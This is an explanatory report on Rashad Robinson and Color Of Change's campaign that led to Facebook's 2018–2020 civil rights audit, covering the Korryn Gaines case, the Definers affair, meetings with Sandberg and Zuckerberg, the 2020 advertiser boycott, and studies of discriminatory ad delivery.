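# Rashad Robinson and the Campaign for Facebook's Civil Rights Audit

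## Why did Rashad Robinson and Color Of Change want Facebook audited?

Facebook's civil rights audit was an outside review of how the company affected racial minorities and other people whom American civil rights law protects. Laura Murphy, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office, led it from May 2018 until July 2020. Facebook agreed to the audit only after civil rights groups had asked for it for about eighteen months. Color Of Change, an online racial justice organization that Rashad Robinson headed from 2011 until 2024, was one of the most persistent.

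In a civil rights audit, outside experts review how a company's products, policies and practices affect people in those protected groups. In his September 2019 speech *Facebook Town Hall Opening Remarks*, Robinson described the Facebook audit as a map of risks across the whole company: hiring and oversight, privacy, content, algorithms, advertising, and unintended harms. He also wanted a concrete plan to fix any problems the auditors found, and permanent staff and procedures to keep them fixed.

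### Color Of Change and the Airbnb audit

James Rucker and Van Jones founded Color Of Change in 2005, after Hurricane Katrina. Rucker came from MoveOn, a progressive group that organized by email, and wanted to use the same method to speak to and for Black people. According to Protocol's *Seven years of toil*, a 2020 profile of the group, the first email went to about 1,200 people, and the group had 10,000 members within weeks. When Robinson joined from the LGBTQ media group GLAAD, Color Of Change had a staff of five and an email list of around 600,000.

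Under Robinson, Color Of Change targeted companies that cared about their reputations and made inaction damaging to them. The group had spent two years urging advertisers to leave Glenn Beck's Fox show after Beck called President Obama a racist, and Fox canceled the show shortly after Robinson joined. It then persuaded Pepsi and Coca-Cola to leave the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that promoted voter ID laws. Members signed petitions while staff met privately with executives, and Robinson made sure the executives understood that the petitions could get worse. He told Protocol that "people want to be part of something that wins," and Color Of Change emailed its members about each victory.

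Around 2013 the group turned its attention to technology companies. It hired a consultant, who worked with the organizer Arisha Hatch to interview workers at Facebook, Twitter, Google and other firms. Hatch came to think that the companies probably meant well but were undoing decades of Black-led work on voting rights, housing discrimination and surveillance.

Airbnb was an early test. Black travelers were using the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack to describe hosts who turned them away, and in 2016 Robinson, Hatch and their colleague Brandi Collins-Dexter went to see the chief executive, Brian Chesky. He asked for two weeks before they launched a campaign. A few weeks later he told them that Airbnb would undergo a civil rights audit, then still a novel idea, and that Murphy would lead it. (An Airbnb spokesperson told Protocol that the company had been considering an audit before the meeting.)

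Murphy's report came out that September. Airbnb set up an anti-discrimination team of engineers and data scientists, later stopped showing guests' photos before booking, and made every user accept a nondiscrimination policy. By 2020 it had removed 1.3 million people for refusing to accept it. The campaigners now had a precedent that included a credible auditor, a public report and changes to the product itself, and they wanted a similar audit of Facebook, a much bigger company.

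### The activists' addresses and Korryn Gaines's account

Color Of Change dates its campaign against Facebook to 2015. Robinson traced it to Aurielle Marie, an activist with Rise Up Georgia in Atlanta, who told the group about Facebook pages devoted to harassing individual Black people. The people running the pages doxxed their targets, posting their phone numbers, home addresses and workplaces, and some called for lynchings. Men with guns turned up at Marie's workplace. Activists elsewhere faced similar harassment, and when they reported the pages, Facebook told them the pages broke no rules.

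The pages finally came down after Color Of Change took the matter to Facebook staff in Menlo Park, California. Robinson did not think this showed that the system worked. If a threatened activist needs a national organization to get her a meeting at headquarters, the ordinary complaints process has failed, and it has presumably failed many people without such an organization to help them.

On August 1, 2016, Baltimore County police went to the apartment of Korryn Gaines, a 23-year-old Black woman, to serve arrest warrants on her and her boyfriend. Hers was for a misdemeanor. According to the Supreme Court of Maryland's opinion in *Cunningham v. Baltimore County* (2024), officers kicked the door open, saw Gaines on the floor with a shotgun, withdrew and called for backup. After a standoff of about six hours, an officer shot and killed her and wounded her five-year-old son, Kodi.

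Gaines had been posting videos of the standoff. During it, police used Facebook's online portal for law enforcement to ask the company to shut off her account, and Facebook deactivated both that and her Instagram account. In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2016), police said that followers were urging Gaines not to surrender, and that negotiators need to talk to a person "without interference or distraction" in such volatile conditions. She was armed, and there was a child in the room. A Facebook spokesperson told The Intercept (*Facebook Removes Potential Evidence of Police Brutality Too Readily, Activists Say*, 2016) that the company had acted to prevent physical harm or death, and that some of the videos also broke its rules on credible threats.

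Robinson objected that companies that do this "are burying our community's stories" and may be helping police cover up violence. His group's petition, *Facebook deactivated her profile on police request. Then police killed her*, argued more generally that when police can switch off the camera, only they get to tell what happened. Lee Rowland, an ACLU attorney, made a narrower argument to The Intercept that video from the person facing the police may be the only record that does not come from the police. In this case, none of the officers involved in the standoff was wearing a body camera.

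The police had a serious reason to keep a crowd from shouting advice at Gaines, who was armed and had a small boy beside her. Part of the campaigners' account is also disputed. Robinson said in 2019 that Facebook had cut off her Facebook Live feed, but a company spokesperson had insisted in 2016 that the videos were never live streams. The campaigners' stronger point, which did not depend on the details of that afternoon, was that Facebook had no public rule for taking down content at the police's request. The company published guidelines for police who wanted a user's data, and it reported how many requests it received. In the second half of 2015 it received 855 emergency requests for data and granted about 73 percent of them. But The Intercept found that the guidelines covered only preserving or handing over information, not taking it down. Outsiders could not tell how often Facebook silenced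 someone because the police had asked, or by what standard. Most of Gaines's videos were still missing a week later, so nobody could check the claims about them either.

### From three demands to an audit

The first response was a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, from a coalition of 41 groups. Center for Media Justice (2016) published the letter, which Color Of Change dates to August 22, 2016. The groups demanded that Zuckerberg explain what had happened to Gaines's account and restore it fully, clarify how Facebook worked with police, and adopt a transparent policy on removing content, but they did not ask for an audit. They also raised the case of Philando Castile, whom police had shot in Minnesota that July. His girlfriend's live video of his death had disappeared from Facebook for about an hour, which the company blamed on a "technical glitch".

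Ozer, Bibring and colleagues (2016), writing for the ACLU of California, the Center for Media Justice and Color Of Change, pressed Facebook in October over police use of its data. This added police surveillance of Black users to the earlier complaint about the police role in removing their posts. Facebook had stopped supplying data to Geofeedia, a social media monitoring firm, the month before.

Seventy-three organizations demanded the audit in a letter on October 31, 2016, which Media Alliance (2016), one of the signers, put online. They asked for "an external audit on the equity and human rights outcomes" of Facebook Live, the company's censorship of content, and its data sharing, followed by a task force to carry out the recommendations. They also wanted clearer removal rules, a way to appeal, and a refusal to share data unless the law required it. A footnote cited Murphy's Airbnb report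 as an example and required that the auditor be independent and be vetted or recommended by a panel of organizations representing the affected communities.

This was a much smaller audit than the one Facebook eventually got. The groups did not ask anyone to examine advertising, hiring or elections.

A Facebook spokeswoman at first told Reuters only that the company was reviewing the letter and welcomed feedback (Fortune, *Rights Groups Ask Facebook to Clarify Its Policies on Content Removal*, 2016). At the end of December, Joel Kaplan, a senior policy executive, replied in writing, conceding that the staff who review posts "sometimes get things wrong" but saying that Facebook was committed to correcting its mistakes (Fortune, 2017).

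The coalition, by then 77 groups, replied by letter on January 18, 2017 (MediaJustice, 2017). They complained that Kaplan had only explained policies that were already public. Users could appeal if Facebook took down a whole profile or page, but not a single post. Facebook was removing activists' posts about racism while leaving up threats against them, and in their experience it dealt with such cases, as it had with Marie's, only after activists intervened directly or the press took notice.

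The letter also shows that the argument had shifted from whether Facebook should examine itself to how it should be done. Facebook had told the coalition that it had already completed an audit of its human rights compliance. The groups replied that this audit was not independent enough and contained no specific recommendations. They wanted an examiner the company did not control and a list of changes for the company to make.

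Grievances against Facebook grew during 2017. Russian operatives had used the platform to target Black, Muslim and LGBTQ Americans around the 2016 election, and Facebook's ad tools had let advertisers exclude some minorities from housing ads. Color Of Change's timeline of its dealings with Facebook (2020) records demands that the company disclose the Russian ads, accounts and posts and regularly convene civil rights groups to advise it on hate. In an October 2017 letter, Muslim Advocates, a legal and educational organization, also called for an outside review of Facebook's effect on civil rights. On November 3, Color Of Change met Facebook in person to discuss the audit that it and its partners wanted, and Facebook agreed to one six months later.

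By the spring of 2018, privacy was front-page news because of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Color Of Change and Muslim Advocates drew on the scandal when they began a joint campaign on April 3. According to Muslim Advocates (2018), the groups wanted auditors to examine Facebook's privacy and security policies and their effects on civil rights. The auditors were also to explain how the company had put its privacy controls into practice, whether it had assessed the risks thoroughly, and whether it had considered civil rights in the process. The campaign also raised older complaints about police access to data, white supremacist organizing, the censorship of Black activists, and the tracking of immigrants by Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Robinson called an independent audit "a critical first step"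 if Facebook wanted to regain its users' trust.

The two groups also complained that Facebook responded to subpoenas, congressional leaders and European regulators, but not meaningfully to the groups themselves. Within a week, a senator made the same request as the groups.

### Booker's question and the announcement of May 2

On April 10, 2018, Zuckerberg was the only witness at a joint hearing of two Senate committees (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data*, 2018). Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, questioned him about discrimination against minorities, particularly in housing ads. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that Zuckerberg agreed that self-reporting was not the best way to hold third parties to account and said, "I'm not happy where we are." He pointed to the volume of content that Facebook had to police. Booker proposed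 that the company let civil rights organizations audit the platform for discrimination.

Facebook announced its audit on May 2, a little over three weeks later. The news came out in Axios' *Facebook commits to civil rights audit, political bias review*. Murphy would guide the audit and gather civil rights groups' views. Relman, Dane & Colfax, a Washington law firm known for housing and employment discrimination cases, would carry it out. Vanita Gupta, who led a coalition called the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, said the commitment and the choice of team encouraged her.

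The same announcement included a second review, of alleged liberal bias at Facebook. Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator from Arizona, would lead it with a team from the law firm Covington & Burling, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would convene meetings between executives and experts. Conservatives had complained for years that Facebook suppressed their views. In 2016, the Senate Commerce Committee opened an inquiry after reports that Facebook's reviewers had suppressed conservative stories in "Trending Topics", a feature that listed popular news. More recently, two conservative video personalities, Diamond and Silk, had told the House Judiciary Committee that Facebook limited the reach of their videos.

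Robinson's organization wanted Facebook to drop the second review. In a petition it circulated that summer, Color Of Change called the bias claims baseless, said that Kyl had a long history of opposing civil and LGBTQ rights, and accused Heritage of denying that racial bias exists. It argued that choosing Kyl and Heritage showed that Facebook did not take the civil rights audit seriously, and that Facebook could protect the audit's integrity only by dropping the Kyl review.

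The complaint of bias had already prompted a Senate inquiry, so "baseless" is too strong, though an inquiry is not proof of bias. The objection to pairing the two reviews is stronger. Federal civil rights law protects people from discrimination by race, sex or religion, but it does not generally protect political opinion from a private company. By announcing the reviews together, Facebook presented a question of legal rights and a partisan grievance as parts of the same problem. The company had an obvious business reason to do so because, as Axios noted, it relied on Republicans to argue for light regulation.

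### Who won the audit?

Color Of Change has openly claimed credit for the audit. In its 2020 timeline, it began the entry for 2018 with the words "Color Of Change Wins Civil Rights Audit", although it shared the credit with partners in the text below.

Color Of Change's own accounts disagree about when it first asked for an audit. The same 2020 statement dates the first call to meetings with Facebook's leadership in 2017. A year before that statement, Robinson had said that Color Of Change made the call with Media Justice (the later name of the Center for Media Justice) in the aftermath of Gaines's death, and that groups like Muslim Advocates joined afterwards. The letters mostly support Robinson's version, since an audit was missing from the August 2016 demands but included in October. But the October signers asked for a human rights audit of censorship and data sharing, and the call for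 a broader "civil rights audit" seems to date from 2017.

Color Of Change made the 2016 demand with other groups. SumOfUs, a corporate watchdog that had started its own petition over Gaines, is first on the list of signers, and Color Of Change is second. Axios, reporting the announcement, credited the Leadership Conference "along with other organizations" with calling for a review in 2017, and did not mention Color Of Change. Congress was also pressing Facebook. Sheryl Sandberg, the company's chief operating officer, had met the Congressional Black Caucus about discrimination in October 2017, months before Booker spoke up. Protocol found that some of Color Of Change's collaborators and some of its targets complained privately about how much credit it received.

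Color Of Change was involved at nearly every stage, from the first Gaines letter to the campaign of April 2018, and it helped create the Airbnb precedent. It has a good claim to having raised the idea of an audit and kept pressing for it. Its claim to having made Facebook agree is weaker, because the company had not acted on the request since October 2016 and agreed three weeks after its chief executive had to testify before the Senate.

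## How did Robinson's dealings with Sandberg and Zuckerberg shape the audit?

Facebook agreed to an audit in May 2018 without promising to publish it. Color Of Change counts more than ten meetings with the company about the audit that year, at first with policy staff. Robinson did not meet with Sandberg until late November, two weeks after a newspaper reported on Facebook's actions against his organization.

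### Definers and the Soros research

*Delay, Deny and Deflect* (Frenkel, Confessore and colleagues, 2018), published in The New York Times on November 14, 2018, reported that Facebook had used Definers Public Affairs, a firm founded by veterans of Republican presidential politics, to discredit its critics. That summer, Definers gave reporters a research document that cast George Soros, the liberal financier, as the hidden force behind a broad movement against Facebook. The firm also pressed reporters to look into financial ties between Soros's family or philanthropies and several groups, including Color Of Change. Soros is Jewish, and far-right conspiracy theorists have long portrayed him as secretly bankrolling the left.

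Soros's foundations had given Color Of Change money, though an official there told the Times that none of the grants were for campaigns against Facebook. Robinson told Democracy Now! (2018) that Soros was not among the group's five biggest donors. Fortune (2018) reported that another of its funders was a foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

Facebook ended its contract with Definers the night the Times story appeared. According to Facebook's *New York Times Update* (2018), Definers had encouraged reporters to ask who was funding Freedom from Facebook, a coalition of the company's critics, to show that it was not the spontaneous grassroots campaign it claimed to be. Facebook called the charge of anti-Semitism "reprehensible and untrue." On a call with reporters the next day, Zuckerberg said that he had learned of the firm from the Times and that nobody had intended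 to attack an individual (Facebook, 2018).

The following week, Elliot Schrage, the outgoing head of communications, gave a fuller account in *Elliot Schrage on Definers* (2018). He wrote that Soros had called Facebook a "menace to society" at Davos that January, and that the company wanted to know whether Soros had a financial motive. Definers later found that Soros was funding several members of Freedom from Facebook and passed documents about this to the press. Schrage took responsibility for hiring the firm. Sandberg added that she had not remembered the firm's name, but that a few emails she received had mentioned it.

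Public relations firms routinely look into who pays for a campaign, but that explains Facebook's treatment of Color Of Change only if the group belonged to Freedom from Facebook. The Times described it as a member, but Robinson said it never was. If he is right, Facebook's explanation does not cover his group. It is also hard to believe that nobody at the company saw that the Soros material might look antisemitic. In July, about a month before Definers circulated its document, protesters at a congressional hearing held up signs showing Zuckerberg and Sandberg, who are both Jewish, as two heads of an octopus encircling the globe. A Facebook official promptly called the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, to flag the image.

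Robinson replied in an open letter to Sandberg and Zuckerberg on November 19. Salon's *A racial justice group got death threats* (2018) published extracts from the letter. In them, he wrote that death threats had risen sharply over the past year, and that a white man in camouflage had approached him at night, recited details about him and shouted racist abuse. He called the use of the "puppet masters" trope intentional and reminded the two executives that an anti-Soros conspiracy theorist had just attacked a synagogue in Pittsburgh.

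Nobody can trace those threats to Definers with any confidence. Theories about Soros were common that autumn, and Robinson mentioned that a Republican leader in the House had tweeted about Soros buying the election. But he also said that journalists had started asking whether his group took Soros's money, a question Definers had been urging them to ask.

The timing of the opposition research angered Color Of Change as much as its content. Brandi Collins-Dexter told BuzzFeed News that the audit talks had been collegial, and that it was "really disturbing" to learn that Facebook had been undermining her group throughout. Color Of Change now wanted Facebook to release the research, publish its data on voter suppression, set a timeline for publishing the audit, and fire Joel Kaplan, the policy executive who had answered the coalition's audit request in 2016.

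Color Of Change's petition *Facebook needs to fire Joel Kaplan*, which the group was still circulating in 2021, cited reports that Kaplan had authorized Definers' work, a decision Schrage had claimed as his own. The better argument against Kaplan concerned his influence over what stayed on the platform. When Donald Trump posted a call to bar Muslims from entering the country in December 2015, Kaplan warned colleagues, "Don't poke the bear," according to Frenkel and colleagues. Facebook says it left the post up because Trump was a candidate and his words were news.

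### The letter of November 28

Robinson wrote again nine days later, this time with Vanita Gupta. In their letter for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Color Of Change (2018), they listed ten harms that civil rights groups had documented:

- predatory and discriminatory advertising, particularly in housing, employment, finance and marketing to children
- too little protection for people of color and women against doxxing and harassment
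- unclear policies on giving information to police or selling it to data companies
- racially targeted ads and posts meant to keep people of color from voting
- misinformation, often in coordinated campaigns, aimed at undoing the gains of marginalized groups
- leaked moderation guidelines that protected white men from hate speech but not Black children
- an internal culture that devalued Black users and employees, and so could not attract and keep Black and Latino staff
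- no credible anti-bias training or civil rights education for employees
- no guarantee that product teams were keeping bias out of the platform's design, including its artificial intelligence, algorithms, machine learning and facial recognition
- no guarantee that Facebook consulted a diverse range of people and institutions when it shared data

The list went well beyond the audit the coalition had requested in 2016, covering advertising, elections, employment and automated systems. Most entries describe things that users or employees had experienced. In the entry on artificial intelligence, however, Robinson and Gupta complained that Facebook could not assure anyone that its engineers were looking for bias before they built things, without naming a biased system.

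They asked Zuckerberg and Sandberg for a personal, public update on the audit, and then made four requests to protect it. They wanted Facebook to appoint a Chief User Advocate, ranked with its most senior executives, who would work closely with civil rights organizations. They also wanted it to publicly review its existing safeguards against civil rights violations and, when the audit ended, to publish a report with recommendations and a timeline for carrying them out. Finally, they asked for a public-facing board committee or task force with enough money and authority to make sure the recommendations were carried out.

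Robinson and Gupta also objected to Facebook's habit of balancing civil rights against conservative complaints. They cited the Kyl review and the company's decision to pair staff training on voter suppression with training on voter fraud. They concluded that "adverse forces and incentives within the company" were undermining the audit, and sent copies of the letter to the board and Kaplan.

### The meeting in Menlo Park

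Sandberg met the Color Of Change delegation at Facebook's headquarters the next day, November 29, for a little over an hour. She apologized, according to several sources in Axios' *Facebook to offer early look at parts of civil rights audit*, and agreed to a public update on the audit by the end of the year. She would not dismiss Kaplan. "Sheryl defended Joel," Robinson said, adding that she had told the group Kaplan was not responsible for Definers. Facebook also did not agree to release the opposition research or the voter suppression data. Zuckerberg stopped by midway and, as Robinson remembered it, said he was glad the meeting was happening, "or something like that, and that was it."

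Hours later the Times reported that Sandberg had asked her staff to find out whether Soros was betting against Facebook's stock. Facebook confirmed the request but said its research into Soros's motives had already begun. Meyer (2018) observed in *Facebook Researched George Soros on Sheryl Sandberg's Orders, Says Report* that this undercut her efforts to distance herself from the affair. In Mother Jones' *Facebook Agrees to Publicize Its Civil Rights Audit*, Robinson distinguished asking for research from using anti-Semitic and anti-Black tropes against critics. He also said his group would not accept any audit that passed through Kaplan's office.

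Still, he had gained something valuable. "Before, it was a black box," he told Mother Jones. Two days before the meeting, the magazine had reported that the groups advising the auditors were frustrated that Facebook had not committed to publishing. His account is well supported. Murphy confirmed in the final 2020 report, *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, that Facebook had not promised publication at the start. NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2020), called Color Of Change and the Leadership Conference instrumental in making the audit public.

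The timing also suggests that Sandberg agreed to publish the audit because Facebook badly needed to show good faith toward the people it had targeted. Months of private meetings had not produced that promise, but Robinson got it within about two weeks of a damaging story. Without publication, outsiders could not have told whether Facebook had followed the audit's advice.

### Sandberg takes over

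The first update came out on December 18, 2018. The day before, other civil rights groups had written to demand the release of the entire audit. They also wanted Zuckerberg to give up the chairmanship and Sandberg to leave the board, according to Muslim Advocates (2018).

In *Update on Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, Murphy wrote that she and Facebook's leadership had agreed that an interim report was "important at this moment." She acknowledged that the news about Definers had deepened the groups' concerns. Since the summer, she and her team had interviewed advocates from 90 organizations, and they had concentrated on voter suppression because of the November midterm elections. Facebook had extended its ban on false information about voting dates and places to cover false claims about how to vote and whether a vote would count. It had also set up a channel for state election officials to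 report suspicious posts and hired voting rights experts to train its staff.

Color Of Change called the update "long on excuses and short on meaningful progress" in a statement that Fox News reported, and repeated its call for a Chief User Advocate. Robinson was harsher in October 2020, in an interview for Knight Foundation's *The Future of Democracy Ep. 24*. He recalled that the update, after about a year of auditing, listed things Facebook would do rather than things it had done. This is unfair to the update, because the audit was then seven months old and the election changes were already in force. His criticism of the rest of the list was more justified, since Murphy herself noted that many of the other changes had developed separately from the audit.

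The bigger change was that Sandberg committed to overseeing the audit herself. In a post published with the update, she also called it one of her top priorities for 2019 (Sandberg, 2018). Robinson told the Knight Foundation that Facebook "really did lean in" over the next six months, and that he was in regular contact with Sandberg and her office.

The second update, dated June 30, 2019, supports his account. In *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, Murphy (2019) reported that Sandberg was leading a Civil Rights Task Force of senior executives, which Facebook had promised to make permanent. The company would bring in civil rights expertise and train task force members and key employees working on the early stages of new products. In March it had also banned explicit praise and support for white nationalism, after months of discussion with civil rights groups and the auditors.

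Robinson called this "a meaningful reversal" by Facebook's leadership and praised Sandberg's "promising commitment." Collins-Dexter said that Facebook had done more about discrimination in six months than in its entire previous history. But the task force met only part of what Robinson and Gupta had asked for. They had wanted a public-facing body backed by the board, but Facebook had set up a group of its own executives. Facebook still had no Chief User Advocate and no procedure for checking new products for discriminatory effects before launch. Color Of Change concluded that government regulators would have to step in.

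Color Of Change had less faith in Zuckerberg than in Sandberg. In early May, while its relations with Sandberg were improving, it joined the shareholder group Majority Action in urging investors to withhold their votes for Zuckerberg's reelection to the board. The two groups argued that he had too much control as both chairman and chief executive. They could not have beaten him, because he controlled about 60 percent of the votes, but their campaign identified a weakness in the audit. Sandberg could take charge of the audit and improve how Facebook worked with civil rights groups, but no one at the company could overrule Zuckerberg.

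### Atlanta and the exemption for politicians

On September 26, 2019, Sandberg spent the day in Atlanta at a forum that Color Of Change had organized. Nearly 100 people took part in five hours of discussion about voter suppression, diversity in the technology industry, content moderation and economic power online. Attendees included Murphy, Gupta, Sherrilyn Ifill of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, and Neil Potts, a public policy director at Facebook. In his opening speech, Robinson thanked Sandberg for bringing "new energy, savvy and drive" to the audit and called her an important partner.

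That same week, Facebook announced that it would exempt most politicians' speech from the rules that applied to everyone else, as Axios' *Facebook meets with civil rights groups* (2019) reported. Politicians were also exempt from its fact-checking program. This was a serious problem for the people in Atlanta, who had come to discuss how to stop voter suppression before the 2020 election. A politician can mislead far more voters than an anonymous account can. The groups pressed Facebook on the issue at the forum.

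Robinson later said that the announcement "blindsided" his group the day before the event and seemed to surprise Sandberg and her team too. Axios confirms that the announcement came that week, but Robinson's recollection is the only evidence that Sandberg was surprised. If he read her correctly, the executive in charge of the audit did not control, or even know about, one of the year's most important decisions on civil rights at Facebook.

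Color Of Change kept talking to the company but also resumed public pressure. In October, just after Zuckerberg defended his approach to speech in an address at Georgetown University, it joined the Leadership Conference and more than 40 other organizations in a letter to him. The letter urged him to take civil rights as seriously as any of Facebook's other goals, according to Open MIC's *More Than 40 Organizations Urge Facebook to Protect Civil Rights* (2019).

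### Trump's posts and the boycott

In May 2020 Facebook left up three posts by President Trump. In two, he made false claims about voting by mail. In the third, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, he wrote, "when the looting starts, the shooting starts." Facebook had rules against voter suppression and inciting violence, some of which the civil rights groups had helped to write. It decided that the posts broke none of them, but the auditors disagreed.

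Robinson, Ifill and Gupta raised the posts with Zuckerberg in a video call on June 1. Kaplan was also on the call. By Robinson's account, Zuckerberg explained why the posts did not violate the policies and why leaving them up was not a mistake, and the three civil rights leaders found themselves "being sort of explained civil rights." Robinson says that by the end of the call he knew an advertising boycott, which his staff had already been planning, was the only way forward.

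Robinson had come to think that Facebook's problem was its incentives. Decisions about enforcing the rules went through the policy department, which also managed the company's relations with Washington, and he believed that Facebook feared the administration more than it feared harm to Black users. He also recalled that early in the pandemic, Sandberg walked him through Facebook's work against COVID-19 misinformation, and he recognized measures that she had told him only months earlier were technically impossible. There is no account of this conversation from Sandberg. Rules about health misinformation may also be easier to enforce than rules about political speech, because Facebook can consult recognized authorities. But the conversation, as Robinson described it, explains why he stopped believing that better arguments would be enough.

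The Stop Hate for Profit boycott began in June, when Color Of Change, the NAACP, the Anti-Defamation League, Free Press and others asked companies to pause their Facebook advertising for July. In a statement that Common Sense Media, another organizer, published at the launch, Robinson told corporations taking a stand against racism to consider how their advertising money was "making Black people less safe online." Nearly 1,000 companies had joined by July 7, including Coca-Cola, Ford, Unilever and Verizon.

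Meanwhile, Zuckerberg announced new measures against voter suppression. Facebook would ban false claims that immigration officials were checking papers at polling places, and would do more to flag false claims about voting in the 72 hours before the November election. According to Fortune (2020), he said the changes had been in development for months and the auditors had recommended them. That is plausible, because the auditors had been working on voter suppression since 2018. The boycott may still have affected when he announced the changes.

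Facebook then invited the organizers to a meeting, and on July 7 Zuckerberg, Sandberg and other executives spent an hour on a video call with Robinson and the heads of the NAACP, the Anti-Defamation League and Free Press. The organizers wanted a top-level executive with civil rights expertise, regular outside audits of hate and misinformation, and the removal of white supremacist groups. Robinson told Abril (2020), in *Facebook boycott organizers on meeting Mark Zuckerberg*, that the executives came "expecting an A for attendance" and did not answer the organizers' questions. Facebook replied that it wanted hate speech gone as much as the organizers did, and said it had spent billions of dollars on the problem and banned over 250 white supremacist groups.

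The other three leaders also said they had heard no commitments. All of them were running the same boycott and had reason to keep up the pressure, but Facebook's reply listed only what it had already done. During the call, the executives said they were about to publish the audit's final report, which Jessica González of Free Press had not received in advance, according to Free Press' *#StopHateForProfit Sees No Commitment to Action at Meeting* (2020). Robinson expected little from the report. He compared Facebook to a patient who keeps getting new dietary advice from the doctor, ignores it, and wonders why his health is no better.

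The report came out the next day. Alongside it, Facebook committed in *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (2020) to hiring a civil rights leader, about nineteen months after Robinson and Gupta had first asked for a Chief User Advocate.

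## What did the audit find about advertising and algorithms?

The final report has four pages on advertising and seven on algorithms, compared with 22 on elections and the census. The auditors credited Facebook with stopping advertisers from targeting housing, job or credit ads by sex, age or ZIP code. They were much less satisfied with Facebook's own software, which can skew an ad's audience even when no advertiser requests it.

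Advertisers on Facebook choose who may see an ad (ad targeting), and Facebook then chooses who in that group actually sees it (ad delivery). Either choice can lead to discrimination, which American law prohibits in advertising for housing, jobs and credit.

### Ethnic affinities

On October 28, 2016, ProPublica reported that it had placed housing ads that excluded Facebook users with certain "ethnic affinities." Facebook's algorithms sorted people into these categories, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) calls the name a euphemism for race. Facebook first defended the categories as a way to show people more relevant ads, then removed them for housing, credit and job ads three months later. The coalition sent its letter demanding an audit three days after the ProPublica story, which was probably too soon for the letter to cover advertising.

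Advertisers still had other ways to exclude people. In September 2018 the ACLU filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission over a tool that let employers advertise roofing, driving and other jobs only to men. The ACLU's lawyer said it was hard to find plaintiffs because "you don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

### One audience, eleven jobs

When Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that user. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also considers how likely people are to click on the ad and how relevant it thinks the ad is. If its software predicts that men will click on an ad more often than women, it will show the ad to men more often, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

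Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether this happens with job ads. They advertised eleven occupations, including lumberjack, janitor, nurse, supermarket clerk and taxi driver, with five different pictures for each. All the ads ran for the same 24 hours, with the same bidding strategy and target audience, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. Only the ads and the job listings they linked to differed.

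Facebook told advertisers the sex and location of the people an ad reached, but not their race. The researchers inferred race using North Carolina's public voter records, which list it. They uploaded lists of about 900,000 white voters from the Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington areas and about 892,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and other areas. When Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen an ad, the researchers counted that person as white, and someone in Charlotte as Black. About one in ten people saw the ads outside these areas, and the researchers could not classify them.

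In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75 percent Black. The audience for janitor ads was mostly Black and mostly female.

The figures for sex are more reliable than those for race. In the job experiment, all the white voters lived in one set of areas and all the Black voters in another, so a regional difference in interest could look like a racial one. When the researchers tested housing ads, they addressed this by running each ad a second time with the races swapped between the areas. The Black share of the audience still ranged from 51 to 72 percent depending on the property, so geography cannot be the whole explanation.

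The skew appeared from the start of a campaign, before many users could have reacted, so Facebook was not only responding to what people wanted. In another experiment, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures almost completely transparent, so that a person saw only a white square. When the target audience was the whole country, ads with the masculine pictures still reached an audience that was about 60 percent men, compared with about 45 percent for the feminine ones. Since users could not see the pictures, Facebook's software was evidently classifying them and predicting who would be interested.

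An ad's budget also affected who saw it. When the researchers ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience was over 55 percent men at the lowest budgets and under 45 percent men at the highest. This fits an earlier hypothesis that women cost more to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose more of the auctions for them. An employer with little money could therefore reach mostly men without choosing an audience by sex.

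### What Facebook changed in 2019

The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook in March 2018. A year later the company settled with the alliance, the ACLU, the Communications Workers of America and several private plaintiffs. The settlement required Facebook to set up a separate process for buying housing, job and credit ads in the United States. Advertisers who used it could not target by age, sex or ZIP code, or by interests that appeared to describe people by race, religion, disability status or another protected characteristic.

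Murphy wrote in the final report that Facebook had made the separate route mandatory across all its ad-buying tools by December 2019. Facebook relied on advertisers to declare what they were selling, and said it used software and human reviewers to catch those who did not. From late August 2019, every advertiser also had to certify that it would follow the nondiscrimination policy. That December, Facebook opened a library of current housing ads that anyone could search, including for ads Facebook had not shown them.

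The separate route and the barred criteria came from the lawsuit that fair housing groups filed two months before the audit began. Murphy put the settlement first on her list of improvements made during the audit and described the list as changes that Facebook had used the audit process to plan and deliver, which gives the audit too much credit. The lawsuit gave the groups an agreement they could enforce, which neither Murphy nor Robinson had. Color Of Change is not among the plaintiffs Murphy named, though Robinson had complained about discriminatory ads and his pressure may have made Facebook more willing to settle.

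The audit itself made a smaller contribution. The auditors publicly followed up on Facebook's promises, and Facebook used their June 2019 update to commit to more than the settlement required, including public libraries of job and credit ads. Facebook later agreed to extend the advertising changes to Canada.

### Why Special Ad Audiences stayed skewed

The settlement also changed a popular tool called Lookalike Audiences. Advertisers uploaded a list of people, such as their customers, and Facebook found other users who resembled them. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced it with Special Ad Audiences, which also found similar users but did not consider age, sex, relationship status, religious or political views, school or ZIP code.

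In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues gave both tools the same lists of New York voters and ran the same ad to the audiences the tools produced. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1 percent of the people the ad reached with the old tool and 91.2 percent with the new one. When the list contained only men, men made up over 99 percent with the old tool and over 95 percent with the new one.

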